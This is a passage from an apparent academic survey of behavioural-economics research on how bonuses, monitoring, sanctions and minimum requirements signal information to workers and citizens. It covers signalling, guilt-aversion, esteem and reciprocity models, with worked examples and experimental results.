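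Dessí and Rustichini (2011), in *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, compared Bénabou and Tirole's theory with a rival. They began with an earlier finding by Gneezy and Rustichini, whose participants did worse on IQ questions when offered a small payment per answer than when offered none. Under Bénabou and Tirole's theory, participants might have taken the small payment as a sign that the test was hard or dull. Under the rival "incomplete contract" account, they used it to infer what the activity was for. People given only a fixed fee infer that they have already been paid and owe their best effort. People offered a payment per answer infer that the point is to earn money, and one cent is not worth much effort.

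Dessí and Rustichini gave 278 students in Toulouse 27 questions from an IQ test, under five payment schemes:

| Payment | Students | Average score | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 fee | 51 | 18.0 | 990 |
| €15 fee and 1 cent per correct answer | 36 | 18.2 | 972 |
| €1 per correct answer, no fee | 105 | 19.4 | 1,090 |
| €15 fee, student chose to add 1 cent per correct answer | 43 | 18.8 | 1,012 |
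| €15 fee, student declined the 1 cent | 7 | 16.7 | 1,003 |
| 1 cent per correct answer, no fee | 36 | 18.2 | 1,103 |

Students who chose the cent for themselves had received no bad news, so Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts that they should do better than students who were simply given it. The rival theory predicts no difference between those groups, but that students who declined the cent should do worse than students who never heard of it. The average scores differ slightly in the directions the two theories predict, but none of the differences is statistically significant, and only seven students declined, so the scores do not show which theory is right. The €1 rate did make students spend longer on the test. Oddly, so did one cent with no fee, perhaps because those students expected more money later in the session.

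The preference for the rival account is based on this experiment together with a second one, in which 81 of the students took another test and set piece rates for each other. This time higher pay did raise scores, mainly among the more talented. Dessí and Rustichini suggest that people responded to what each experiment seemed to be for, which was plainly intelligence in the first and money in the second. The students also offered higher rates to partners who had scored well before. Bénabou and Tirole's bonus model predicts the opposite, but the result fits their broader point about sorting. If pay improves the work of talented people most, a generous rate suggests that the person offered it is talented.

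Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues (2015), in *Bad news*, built an experiment to match the model's assumptions. According to Suvorov, one of the team, working hard on a task cost the agent either 15 or 45 points, with equal probability, and earned him and the principal 30 each. The principal knew the cost and could offer a bonus of 20, while the agent had only a hint about the cost that was right three times out of four. The agent also had a project of his own with the same cost. The principal had no stake in that project and the bonus did not apply to it, so the bonus could affect his effort there only through what he inferred from the offer.

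The 156 participants, students in Moscow, played 20 rounds with informed principals and 12 with principals who did not know the cost. Informed principals offered the bonus 80% of the time when the cost was high and 32% of the time when it was low. By Bayes' rule, before taking his own hint into account, an agent should therefore have raised his estimate of the probability that the task was costly from 50% to 71% if he was offered a bonus, and lowered it to 23% if he was not.

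Agents seem to have understood this. A bonus strongly increased their effort on the joint project but lowered the chance that they worked hard on their own project by about 23 percentage points. When the principal was uninformed, a bonus had no significant effect on their own project. Agents needed practice to make the inference. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the drop was 6 points in the first ten rounds, too small to distinguish from chance, and 34 points in the last ten.

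This is good evidence for the mechanism, in a setting designed to make it visible. It is also consistent with part (i) of the proposition. The bonus never backfired on the task it was meant to encourage, so a company that looked only at that task would have judged the bonus a success.

In a field experiment in Uganda with 4,863 potential applicants, Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the advertised earnings of a new job as a village health promoter. Women who heard of higher earnings thought that the job did less good for the community, so the bad news was about the purpose of the work rather than its difficulty or the applicant's ability. Higher pay attracted 36% more applications but discouraged the most socially motivated candidates, who tended to stay longer and perform better.

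Payment can also suggest danger. In *Informative inducement*, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments on how people judge medical and other research studies that offer volunteers different payments. *Pill or bill* (2019) reports that people thought the studies were riskier when the payment was larger, but an earlier study by Bentley and Thacker had found no such relation.

*Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments* (Deversi and Spantig, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which 47 managers and 401 employees of a software company played a game where a manager could pay for a bonus to encourage cooperation. Some managers first learned how cooperative employees had been in an earlier study, and their employees knew this. A bonus from an informed manager did not make employees more pessimistic about their colleagues. Employees expected managers to pay for a bonus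 when cooperation was high, so they took it as a reward. The managers' private information was about other people rather than the task, but the finding bears on any model of this kind. What agents infer from a policy depends on when they think principals use it, and economists may assume something different.

Motivation can also fall after a reward because of what agents learn from their own effort, rather than because of the principal's choice. *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives* describes a model in which neither the principal nor the agent knows how effort turns into results. Incentives get people to try, and some then discover that they are less able than they had thought and do less. Data from a field experiment that paid students, parents and teachers in fifty Houston schools are consistent with this model. Bremzen and colleagues could separate the two explanations because their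 agents could react to the bonus before seeing any results.

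## Can control tell agents that most other people shirk?

An employee can know exactly how dull his job is and how good he is at it, yet have little idea whether his colleagues work hard when nobody checks. His employer has usually seen more people do the job than he has. If she starts to monitor everyone, he may infer that many of his colleagues shirk, and if he wants to behave as others do, he may start to shirk too. Sliwka (2007) models this idea in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm*. Unlike Bénabou and Tirole's model of bonuses, this model applies even when agents know everything about the task.

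### Selfish, fair and conformist agents

Sliwka assumes three types of agent. Selfish agents care only about their own payoff, while fair agents also care somewhat about the principal's. Conformists are unsure what behavior is appropriate, so they act like fair agents if they expect most of the non-conformists to be fair, and like selfish agents otherwise. The rationale is that people who harm someone for their own gain feel remorse only if they think many others would too.

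Let μ be the share of conformists among all agents, and η the share of fair agents among the rest. The principal learns whether η is high (above one half) or low (below it), while the agents know only that either is possible. A principal is an optimist if she learns that η is high and a pessimist if she learns that it is low. Sliwka argues that the principal knows more than the agents because she has experience with other employees. Large firms, for example, have software that tracks performance across their locations.

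The principal then either controls the agent or trusts him, which means leaving him free. Write Π(fair, free) for what she earns from a free agent who acts fairly, and so on for the other cases. Sliwka assumes three things about these payoffs:

- She earns more from agents who act fairly: Π(fair, free) > Π(selfish, free) and Π(fair, control) ≥ Π(selfish, control).
- Control helps her more against selfish behavior: Π(selfish, control) − Π(selfish, free) > Π(fair, control) − Π(fair, free).
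- Control never hurts her if she knows how the agent will act: Π(selfish, control) > Π(selfish, free) and Π(fair, control) ≥ Π(fair, free).

The assumption that control helps more against selfish behavior makes the sorting condition hold. To support this assumption, Sliwka cites a study of call centers by Nagin and colleagues, in which changes in monitoring affected cheating less among employees who thought well of their employer.

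### The model in the minimum-requirement game

Sliwka applies the model to Falk and Kosfeld's game, arguing that a principal who has never met her agent can only be expressing doubt about people in general. Suppose that fair agents give 40 points, which leaves both players with 80. The principal's payoffs then satisfy all three assumptions:

| | Agent is free | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts fairly | 80 | 80 |
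| Agent acts selfishly | 0 | 20 |

Now suppose that optimists trust, pessimists control, and agents know this. A conformist gives 40 when free and 10 under the minimum. By trusting, the principal gains 60 points from each conformist and loses 20 from each selfish agent, while fair agents make no difference. Trust is therefore worthwhile if

60μ ≥ 20(1 − μ)(1 − η)

which simplifies to

μ ≥ (1 − η)/(4 − η)

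Let η be 0.8 when it is high and 0.3 when it is low. An optimist then trusts if conformists make up at least 6.25% of agents. A pessimist expects to lose more to selfish agents, so she trusts only if conformists make up at least 18.9%.

Trust is a credible sign of optimism only when the share of conformists is between 6.25% and 18.9%. Below that range, even an optimist prefers to impose the minimum. Above it, a pessimist would also leave agents free to pass for an optimist, and agents could infer nothing from their freedom.

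At 10%, optimists trust and pessimists control. Average effort is 32.8 points under trust and 18.1 under control. Most of this gap exists because the two principals face different agents:

| Share of fair agents (η) | Average effort if free | Average effort under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | **32.8** | 31.6 |
| 0.3 | 14.8 | **18.1** |

The figures in bold occur in equilibrium. If the optimist imposed the minimum, her agents' average effort would fall by only 1.2 points. The pessimist's agents give 3.3 points more effort under the minimum than they would without it.

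This affects how well Sliwka's model explains Falk and Kosfeld's results. Sliwka proves that average effort is higher without the restriction, but the proof compares the optimist's agents with the pessimist's. In Falk and Kosfeld's main treatments, the same agents stated what they would give with and without the minimum, so differences between groups of agents cannot explain the result. In the model, only conformists give less under the minimum, and this equilibrium cannot contain many of them. Even a pessimist who thought that η was zero would trust if conformists made up more than a quarter of agents. This limit is higher if fair agents are less generous, reaching one half if they give 20. The model can therefore explain why some agents give less under the minimum, but it can hardly explain why most did in the experiment, unless principals reason less carefully than it assumes.

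As is common in signaling games, the model can have more than one equilibrium. Sliwka's 2006 working paper shows that if agents initially expect at least half of the non-conformists to be fair, every principal controlling is also an equilibrium. In the example, agents expect 55% to be fair if both values of η are equally likely, which meets this condition. Agents then learn nothing new from the minimum, so conformists still give 40 under it, no principal has a reason to trust, and control has no hidden cost.

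### Fixed pay as a sign of trust

Sliwka also uses the model to explain why some firms pay fixed salaries when they could pay by results. A fixed salary can show that the employer expects people to work without being paid for each result. But if there are many conformists, pessimistic employers would offer a fixed salary too. An optimistic employer can then set herself apart by adding a raise that employees receive whatever they do.

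In the minimum-requirement game with 30% conformists, a principal who convinced agents that she was an optimist by leaving them free would gain 15.2 points per agent if she was one and 8.2 if she was a pessimist. Both types would therefore do it. If she also had to give up 10 points for each agent she left free, only an optimist would do it, because a pessimist would lose more than she gained. Agents could then believe that a principal who trusted them was an optimist. In the same way, a raise that isn't tied to effort can increase effort by persuading conformists that most of their colleagues are fair.

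### When control improves the norm

So far the set of agents has been fixed, but employees who dislike control can leave. Sliwka considers a firm in which conformists follow their colleagues rather than people in general. Suppose it has 30 fair employees, 70 selfish ones and some conformists. When the employer introduces monitoring, 50 of the selfish employees take other jobs, but all 30 fair employees stay because they do not mind being monitored. The fair employees now outnumber the 20 remaining selfish ones, so the conformists become fair.

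Monitoring still reveals that the employer found many selfish people, but it has removed enough of them that this finding is out of date. In this example, more than 40 of the 70 selfish employees must leave for the norm to improve. If all the fair employees stay, the employer always prefers control, so trusting can no longer serve as a signal.

The result depends on whom conformists compare themselves with. If they follow the population at large, the departures do not reassure them, and monitoring still makes them selfish. The result also depends on who leaves. If monitoring drives away mainly conscientious people, perhaps because they find it insulting, it makes the workforce less conscientious. If it drives away enough of them, even a pessimistic principal prefers to trust, so agents again learn nothing about the principal's beliefs from being trusted.

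Sliwka expects the signaling effect to be strongest in large firms and new departments, where employees cannot easily see how hard others work. It should be weak in a small team whose members see each other work all day.

### Principals who have seen what others did

*Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (Danilov and Sliwka, 2013) tested the model by varying what principals knew. An agent in the experiment chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was also the percentage chance that a project would succeed and earn the principal €12. Effort e cost him e²/1200 euros. The principal paid him either a fixed €5 or €5 only if the project succeeded. A selfish agent would choose 0 under the fixed wage and 30 under pay for success. Agents stated an effort for each contract (the strategy method).

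In one treatment, principals had no information about other agents. In the other, they first saw the efforts of ten agents from an earlier session. Agents in the second treatment knew that their principal had seen these efforts but did not see them themselves, so any difference in behavior between the treatments must come from knowing that the principal was informed.

Danilov and Sliwka later repeated the experiment with one change, a €2 charge to the principal for using pay for success. Average efforts in the two experiments, with about 30 agents in each treatment, were as follows:

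| Charge for using pay for success | Contract | Uninformed principal | Informed principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed wage | 35.4 | 52.9 |
| None | Pay for success | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| €2 | Fixed wage | 28.5 | 41.8 |
| €2 | Pay for success | 46.9 | 35.0 |

Without the charge, agents on the fixed wage exerted nearly 50% more effort when an informed principal had chosen it than when an uninformed one had. Their effort choices fit Sliwka's three types well. In both treatments, one fifth of agents chose an effort below 3, as selfish agents would. The increase came from agents in the middle of the range. About a third chose an effort between 3 and 34 when the principal was uninformed, but none did when she was informed. Principals still earned less from the fixed wage than from paying for success.

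The €2 charge changed what agents could infer, because a principal who pays extra to make wages depend on success has presumably seen a lot of shirking. Agents worked significantly less under that contract when the principal was informed, as a hidden cost of control requires. This result also counts against the possibility that agents worked harder merely because an informed principal could compare them with others, since that would have raised effort under both contracts.

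Danilov and Sliwka tested the two steps of the explanation separately. They asked new participants to guess what efforts an informed principal had seen under the fixed wage. The average guess was 62 if she had then chosen that wage and 49 if she had chosen pay for success, so people do infer from her choice what she had seen. The evidence that such beliefs change behavior is weaker. Under the fixed wage, agents who saw a selection of generous efforts chose 37, while those who saw a selection of selfish ones chose 28. The difference was only weakly significant, perhaps because the instructions told agents that the examples had been selected.

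### The same test with a minimum requirement

The results are less encouraging in the minimum-requirement game. The online appendix to the published version of Danilov and Sliwka's article reports a test with 79 agents whose principals were uninformed and 78 whose principals had seen what ten earlier agents gave. Agents with uninformed principals gave 21.2 points on average when free and 18.5 under the minimum. Those with informed principals gave 20.9 and 17.8.

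The fall is 2.7 points with informed principals, which is only weakly significant (p = 0.067), and 3.1 points with uninformed ones, which is not significant (p = 0.21). The difference between the two falls is far from significant. Informing the principal therefore did not measurably make control more harmful, contrary to what Danilov and Sliwka had expected.

Their 2013 version looked more favorable. With about 30 agents in each group, those subject to the minimum gave an average of 16.2 points if the principal was informed and 22.2 if she was not. Most of that gap disappeared in the larger sample.

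Agents also guessed what others would give. With informed principals, they expected 20.3 points from free agents and 16.6 from those under the minimum, a clearly significant difference. This fits Sliwka's account, but agents made these guesses after choosing their own amounts, and people often assume that others act as they do.

### Sanctions that reveal how many people cheat

Governments face a similar problem, since a crackdown on tax evasion may suggest that evasion is common. Van der Weele (2012), in *The Signaling Power of Sanctions in Social Dilemmas*, modeled this with egoists and conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they think others are likely enough to do the same. Unlike Sliwka's conformists, whose preferences change when they learn about other people, conditional cooperators have fixed preferences but need to know whether others will take advantage of them.

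An earlier version, *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (2007), contains an example with two citizens. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Conditional cooperators get an extra 1 when both cooperate. A sanction g reduces the payoff of anyone who defects. Before any sanction, an egoist always gains 1 by defecting, so he cooperates only if g is at least 1. A conditional cooperator cooperates if the chance that the other citizen will cooperate is at least 1 − g.

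The government knows the share of conditional cooperators, while citizens initially consider every share equally likely. Sanctions cost the government money in proportion to their size. If the government values cooperation at 1.28 times the cost of a sanction of 1, van der Weele's formulas imply that it sets a sanction of 1 when fewer than 60% of citizens are conditional cooperators, and a sanction of about 0.18 otherwise. A conditional cooperator who sees the mild sanction infers that the share is at least 60%. Since he is also one himself, he puts the chance that the other citizen is one too at about 82%, which is just enough to make him cooperate.

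The severe sanction makes citizens think worse of each other, but compliance does not fall because the sanction forces everyone to cooperate. Someone who looked only at compliance would miss this harm. By contrast, control can lower effort in Sliwka's version of the minimum-requirement game because a minimum of 10 leaves agents free to stop giving the other 30.

*Sanctions that Signal* (Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, 2011) tested for such an effect with 243 participants in groups of three. Two players each chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each earned the lower of the two efforts minus 0.85 times his own, so high effort paid only if the other player matched it. The third player earned a quarter of the lower effort. The game had two rounds, and only the third player saw what happened in the first.

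In the second round, a sanction in some groups deducted half a point from each player for every point by which his effort fell short of 170. Either the experimenters imposed it regardless of behavior, or the third player chose it at a cost of 4 points. A player who had worked hard and then saw the third player choose the sanction had reason to think that his partner had not worked hard. A player who had made little effort learned nothing about his partner, because the sanction might have been a response to his own low effort.

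The results fit this reasoning. Both kinds of sanction raised effort by similar amounts among players who had made little effort. Among those who had worked hard, the experimenters' sanction raised effort, but the third player's had no detectable effect. The samples were small, and the abstract of the 2013 published version concludes only that the signal significantly reduces the effect of sanctions, not that it eliminates it. Resentment is an unlikely explanation, since the third player gained only when the other two did.

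Players reacted to what they thought a sanction implied about their partners, but the inference was not justified. Third players imposed sanctions in 29 of 49 groups. The lower of the two players' first-round efforts averaged 135 in those groups and 138 in the others, which is not a significant difference.

### When a law should be mild

*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) offers a more general theory, in which people care how others judge them. If only the worst 3% of people evade tax, an evader looks like one of them. Evasion carries less stigma if 40% of people do it, because an evader then looks much less unusual. A harsh penalty that suggests evasion is common therefore weakens one of the reasons not to evade.

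When a government knows how public-spirited people are but citizens don't, it has a reason to set milder penalties than it would if everyone knew, because mild penalties suggest that nearly everyone complies. In equilibrium, citizens account for this motive and infer the truth, but harsher penalties would lead them to underestimate how public-spirited people are. This applies only if penalties are costly to use, since otherwise the government can set whatever level produces the compliance it wants.

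The conclusion reverses when the government's private information is about harm. People may infer from a high tax on a pollutant that it is more dangerous than they thought, and those who care about others will then avoid it because of the harm as well as the tax. The government should then set the tax higher than it would if everyone knew the danger. Similarly, a monitored employee might infer that mistakes in his job are serious, rather than that his colleagues are careless.

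Bénabou and Tirole find that the bad news an incentive conveys can weaken its effect but never outweigh it, as with bonuses in their earlier model. But strong incentives in one area can also suggest that people are generally selfish, which can weaken norms in areas that the law does not reach and that depend on social pressure alone.

Rules can also signal that other people are willing to cooperate. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which players could contribute to a common pool. A mild penalty for not contributing had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but raised contributions significantly when the players had voted for it, because the votes showed that others intended to contribute. Bénabou and Tirole also cite survey evidence from Britain that introducing the COVID-19 lockdown led more people to believe that most others approved of such measures.

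## Why would an agent care what the principal expects of him?

Sliwka's conformists care about the principal only as a source of information about other people. A newspaper report that most employees shirk would affect them as much as their own employer's decision to monitor them. In other models, the agent cares about the principal herself. He may dislike disappointing her, want her good opinion, or want to treat her as she has treated him.

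### Guilt aversion

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) call a person guilt-averse if he suffers when he believes he has let others down. His guilt depends on what he thinks they expected to get. This is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about someone else's belief. In ordinary game theory, payoffs depend only on what people do, so Charness and Dufwenberg use psychological game theory, in which payoffs can also depend on beliefs.

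In their game, the principal can decline to deal with the agent, and each then gets $5. If she goes ahead, he can keep $14 and leave her nothing, or he can take $10 and roll a die that gives her $12 five times out of six. Rolling gives her $10 on average. Because of the die, a principal who gets nothing cannot tell whether the agent cheated her or she was unlucky.

Suppose the agent thinks that she put the chance of his rolling at τ. She then expected 10τ dollars, and he lets her down by that amount if he keeps the $14. If γ is his sensitivity to guilt, his payoffs are

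- 14 − γ × 10τ if he keeps the $14
- 10 if he rolls

He rolls if γτ is greater than 0.4. An agent with γ = 0.8 rolls if he thinks she put the chance of his rolling above 50%, and an agent with γ below 0.4 never rolls. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, since an agent may cheat a principal only because he thinks she expected him to.

*Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) gives a more general treatment. It starts from psychologists' view that guilt typically comes from harming a relationship partner. Most of the economic experiments, however, pair anonymous strangers.

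### Guilt in the minimum-requirement game

Schnedler and Vadovic use guilt aversion to explain the hidden cost of control. Their agent's utility is

120 − x − θ × max{0, 2(μ − x)}

where μ is the number of points he thinks the principal expects him to give up and θ is his sensitivity to guilt. Each point by which he falls short of μ saves him 1 and costs her 2, so it adds 2θ to his guilt. If θ is above one half, falling short is not worth it. Giving more than μ costs him points and spares him no guilt, so he gives exactly μ. At θ = ½ he is indifferent between meeting the expectation and falling short, and below that he acts like a selfish agent.

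Suppose θ is 1, and the agent thinks the principal expects 30 points if she leaves him free and 10 if she imposes the minimum. His utility is then as follows, with his best choice in bold.

| Agent gives up (x) | Free (μ = 30) | Minimum of 10 (μ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | not allowed |
| 10 | 70 | **110** |
| 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 30 | **90** | 90 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 |

He gives 30 when free and 10 under the minimum, so control has a hidden cost of 40 points to the principal.

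In equilibrium, her expectations must be correct and she must prefer the choice she makes. Here she earns 60 points by leaving him free and 20 by restricting him, so she leaves him free. Schnedler and Vadovic call this an open-door equilibrium, which exists whenever she expects at least as much from a free agent as from a restricted one. If she expects 10 from a free agent and 30 from a restricted one, she imposes the minimum and he gives 30. They call this a closed-door equilibrium, and in it control has no hidden cost. If she expects the same amount either way, both equilibria exist.

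In an open-door equilibrium, the hidden cost deters principals from restricting agents, so none of them incurs it. The model therefore does not explain why many principals in experiments restrict agents who react badly.

The model is also fragile because it assumes that every agent is guilt-averse. Suppose half of all agents were selfish and the principal could not tell which. If guilt-averse agents gave 30 when free to choose, she would expect only 15 on average, so an agent who wanted only to meet her expectation would give 15. She would then expect 7.5, and so on down to 0. Under the minimum, the same reasoning ends at 10. So if any agents are selfish and the principal's expectations are correct, there is no voluntary effort for control to reduce. The model can avoid this if guilt-averse agents measure themselves against what she expects of a decent person, rather than what she expects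 on average. Charness and Dufwenberg's game does not have this problem because an agent there can only roll or not roll, so he cannot reduce his effort gradually.

### Where the expectations come from

The game gives no reason for the principal to expect 30 from a free agent and 10 from one subject to the minimum, rather than the reverse. Schnedler and Vadovic acknowledge that the source of initial beliefs is "un-modeled" in games of this kind. They propose that control lowers expectations when the agent considers it illegitimate. Von Siemens objects that it can be unclear which expectations are reasonable, since the theory also permits an equilibrium in which principals correctly expect more from the agents they control.

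The principal in this model has no private information, so control is not a signal in Kreps and Sobel's sense. The agent already knows what she would expect of him with and without control, and her choice only settles which expectation applies. Guests behave differently at a formal dinner and at a barbecue because everyone knows what manners go with each, even if the host's choice tells them nothing new about her. Control can likewise select one pattern of behavior over another without conveying any information. Even a coin toss that decided whether to restrict the agent could have this effect, if everyone took it for granted that people expect less of a restricted agent.

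A model can add private information by letting principals differ in what they expect. A principal who leaves the agent free gives up a certain 20 points, so she presumably expects him to give more than 10. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) credit Battigalli and Dufwenberg with this reasoning about trust in general. Someone who trusts despite an attractive alternative shows that she expects a lot, and she will be more disappointed if let down. This would explain why McCabe, Rigdon and Smith found that people were substantially more likely to reward trust when the person who trusted them had given up more.

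A restriction is harder to interpret, because it suggests that the principal did not expect more from a free agent than from a restricted one, but she might still expect him to give well above the minimum. A pessimist who restricts the agent also never learns whether she was wrong. If she had left him free, he might have thought that she expected 30 and given 30.

If expectations are what matter, an employer could simply state them. Ghatak and Wahhaj (2020), in *Guilt, Esteem, and Motivational Investments*, model a contract that names an effort level, which the agent feels guilty about missing. He chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also his chance of success, and receives a bonus b if he succeeds. Effort costs him e²/2. If the contract names an effort of c, his guilt is ψ(c − e)²/2, and his best choice is

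e = (b + ψc) / (1 + ψ)

With a bonus of 0.3 and a named effort of 0.6, he chooses 0.3 if he feels no guilt, 0.45 if ψ is 1 and 0.5 if ψ is 2. The employer can pay to raise ψ, for example through training that builds loyalty. Each increase raises his effort by less than the one before, because guilt never moves him past the named effort. Ghatak and Wahhaj conclude that firms that become better at measuring output will generally rely more on bonuses and less on guilt.

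Schnedler and Vadovic's formula similarly implies that a principal who imposed a minimum of 10 but convinced the agent that she still expected 30 would get 30. Convincing him would be difficult, since the minimum suggests that she has doubts.

### Wanting the principal's good opinion

Guilt depends on what the principal expected beforehand, while esteem depends on what she thinks of the agent afterwards. In *Paying Respect* (2007), Ellingsen and Johannesson argue that workers value what they believe others think of them, as well as money. They give the example of academics near retirement who keep working hard even though their salary hardly changes.

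Ellingsen and Johannesson (2008), in *Pride and prejudice*, add that the value of esteem depends on who gives it. Control lowers morale in their model because it signals that the principal is not worth impressing. In simplified form, the agent's utility is

own points + a × principal's points + s × principal's estimate of the chance that he is generous

Here a is the agent's concern for the principal's payoff, and s is how much he values her good opinion. He values it more if he thinks she is generous herself. In an earlier version of the model by Ellingsen and Johannesson, people who really are generous can also take more pride in being seen as generous, but the example below leaves this out.

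Suppose a is 0.25 for generous agents and 0 for selfish ones. Giving up a point lowers a selfish agent's utility by 1 but a generous agent's by only 0.5, because he values the two points that the principal gains at 0.25 each. Neither would give anything voluntarily if he did not care about esteem. Let s be 30 if the principal is generous and 5 if she is selfish, and suppose for now that generous principals leave agents free and selfish ones impose the minimum.

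An agent who is left free then knows that his principal is generous. A selfish agent would give as many as 30 points to have her think him generous, so a generous agent must give 30 to set himself apart, and the selfish agent gives 0. Giving 30 lowers the generous agent's utility by 15, but being thought generous raises it by 30.

When the principal imposes the minimum, the agent knows that she is selfish. Selfish agents give the required 10 and would give at most 5 more for her good opinion, so a generous agent gives 15 to show that he isn't selfish. He cuts his gift in half because he values a selfish principal's opinion less.

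These are the amounts in the earlier example, where restricting was worthwhile only if the principal thought that more than 60% of agents were selfish. The equilibrium therefore holds if generous principals think that 40% are selfish and selfish principals think that 70% are. Von Siemens points out that the model needs such a difference in beliefs to explain why some principals control and others do not. The difference is plausible because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

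The esteem model predicts, unusually, that generous agents would give more under a minimum that the principal did not choose. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the minimum applied, and half of all principals were generous. An agent would then value his principal's opinion at 17.5 on average, whether or not the minimum applied. To stand out from selfish agents, a generous agent would need to give 18 points without the minimum but 28 with it, because selfish agents would already be giving 10. In this model, a minimum can make generous agents give less only through what it reveals about the principal.

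Esteem also requires the principal to have at least some evidence of what the agent did, while guilt does not. In the die game, a guilt-averse agent feels bad about keeping the $14 even though the principal will never know.

### Reciprocity without a signal

In von Siemens's model, the agent responds to how the principal treats him and does not care what she is like. Freedom counts as kind there as long as most agents are selfish, because selfish agents gain from it while reciprocal agents end up with fewer points. Von Siemens gives reciprocal agents the utility

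own points + η × principal's kindness × agent's kindness

where η is the strength of their concern for reciprocity. Since the two kindness scores are multiplied, an agent gains by answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

Suppose that 40% of agents are reciprocal, that η is 400, and that a free agent can give 0, 10 or 30. Leaving agents free is kind to the 60% who are selfish (+½) and unkind to the rest (−½), so its average kindness is 0.1. Imposing the minimum has an average kindness of −0.1. The agent's own kindness ranges from −½ for the least he can give to +½ for the most, so the kindness of giving 10 is −⅙ when he is free and −½ under the minimum. A reciprocal agent then has the following utility.

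| Agent gives up (x) | Free | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | not allowed |
| 10 | 103 | **130** |
| 30 | **110** | 70 |

A reciprocal agent gives 30 when free and 10 under the minimum. As reciprocal agents become more common, granting freedom becomes less kind on average, so an agent needs a stronger concern for reciprocity, η, to respond to it. In this example, η must be above 300. If 45% of agents were reciprocal, it would have to be above 600, and at 50% the effect would disappear. That fits poorly with Falk and Kosfeld's finding that most agents gave less under the minimum. However, von Siemens shows that the 50% cutoff depends on how one defines kindness, and that under some other definitions a majority could respond this way.

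In Ellingsen and Johannesson's model, a principal who leaves agents free is probably generous, but in this model she is probably selfish. A selfish principal expects 24 points from leaving agents free and 20 from restricting them, so she leaves them free. A reciprocal principal dislikes being kind to people who mostly will not return it, and gets some satisfaction from being unkind to people who give as little as they can. With the same η of 400, her utility is 20 if she leaves agents free and 40 if she restricts them, so she restricts them. Agents could work out the principal's likely type from her choice, but it would not change what they do.

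This is why von Siemens expects the hidden cost to be as large among experienced workers, who learn little from a new restriction, as among other workers. Schnedler and Vadovic's version of guilt aversion should imply the same, because control in their model does not work by conveying information. A large hidden cost among experienced workers would therefore be evidence against signaling models, but it would not show that reciprocity was the cause.

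Such a test would need workers who know their boss well but whom she hardly knows, as in a large department. A boss who has worked with someone for years may know whether he is the reciprocal type. If she does, leaving him free is unkind by von Siemens's definition, because she knows that he will end up with 90 points rather than 110. The hidden cost would then vanish for a reason unrelated to signaling.

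### Do people try to meet expectations?

After agents had decided whether to roll, Charness and Dufwenberg asked them to guess how likely principals had thought they were to roll. They paid $5 for a guess within five percentage points. In the version without messages that used the payoffs above, agents who rolled guessed 54.2% on average, and those who kept the money guessed 39.6%. Guilt aversion predicts this difference, but the false consensus effect could also produce it, by making an agent's belief a result of his choice instead of its cause. An agent who has decided to roll may assume that most people would, and that principals therefore expect it.

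To rule this out, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues told agents what their partners expected. (Two of the four researchers had proposed the esteem model.) The researchers first asked the partners to guess how people would behave and paid them for accuracy. The partners did not know that the agents would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The agents saw the guesses before choosing and knew that their partners had not known the guesses would be shared.

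The team ran three experiments with students in Sweden and Norway. In the first, one player divided 120 Swedish kronor between himself and a recipient. In the second, a player received 250 Norwegian kroner when his partner sent him 50, and then decided how much to return. The third was Charness and Dufwenberg's die game, with the payoffs converted into kroner.

| Experiment | Pairs analyzed | What partners expected | What happened | Correlation between expectation and generosity |
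|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 120 kronor | 84 | 32% given | 24% given | −0.08 |
| Returning money | 88 | 41% returned | 43% returned | 0.09 |
| Die game | 44 | 43% roll | 61% rolled | −0.07 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant. In the die game, the partners of agents who rolled expected slightly less of them (41.6%) than the partners of agents who kept the money (45.7%), the reverse of the original pattern. Yet 65% of agents in the first experiment gave something, although neither the recipients nor the experimenters could tell who had given what. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that guilt about letting others down plays little part, and suggest that pride, shame or a taste for redistribution may explain the generosity.

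Each experiment is too small to exclude a modest effect. Roughly pooling the three gives a correlation of about −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.13, so a strong general tendency to meet expectations is unlikely. But a correlation near zero can also arise if people react in opposite ways, or if the same person reacts differently to modest and ambitious expectations. *The limits of guilt* supports the second possibility. Players gave more to recipients who expected more, but only up to a point. High expectations did not increase gifts further and tended to reduce them, perhaps because they seemed greedy.

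Expectations may matter more after a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg found that agents were much more likely to roll when they could first send the principal a message, especially if they promised to roll. Guilt aversion can explain this, because the promise raises her expectation, he knows this, and cheating her would therefore make him feel worse. But he may simply dislike breaking his word. Christoph Vanberg reported evidence for this in 2008, from an experiment in which changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises. *Promises and Expectations* describes a later experiment that varied how much recipients could rely on a promise. People were more likely to keep a promise when the recipient had more reason to rely on it, so both motives seem to matter.

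The players in the minimum-requirement game are strangers who have made each other no promises, and the evidence for guilt aversion is weakest in that setting. Guilt is a more plausible explanation in an office, where an employee might promise his manager a report by Friday and then learn that she has asked a colleague to prepare one too. His promise still stands, but he now knows that she was not relying on it.

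## Can being controlled change how agents see themselves?

In Ellingsen and Johannesson's esteem model, a generous agent gives 30 points so that the principal will think well of him. He may also want to think well of himself. If he is unsure how generous he is, he can judge himself by his actions, as a stranger would. Economists call this self-signaling. An act he did not choose is poor evidence of his character, so control may remove one of his reasons to act well.

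Control may also change an agent's loyalties. A worker under strict supervision may stop identifying with his colleagues or his firm, and then want to put in less effort. This can happen even if he infers nothing about the principal.

### Judging oneself by one's acts

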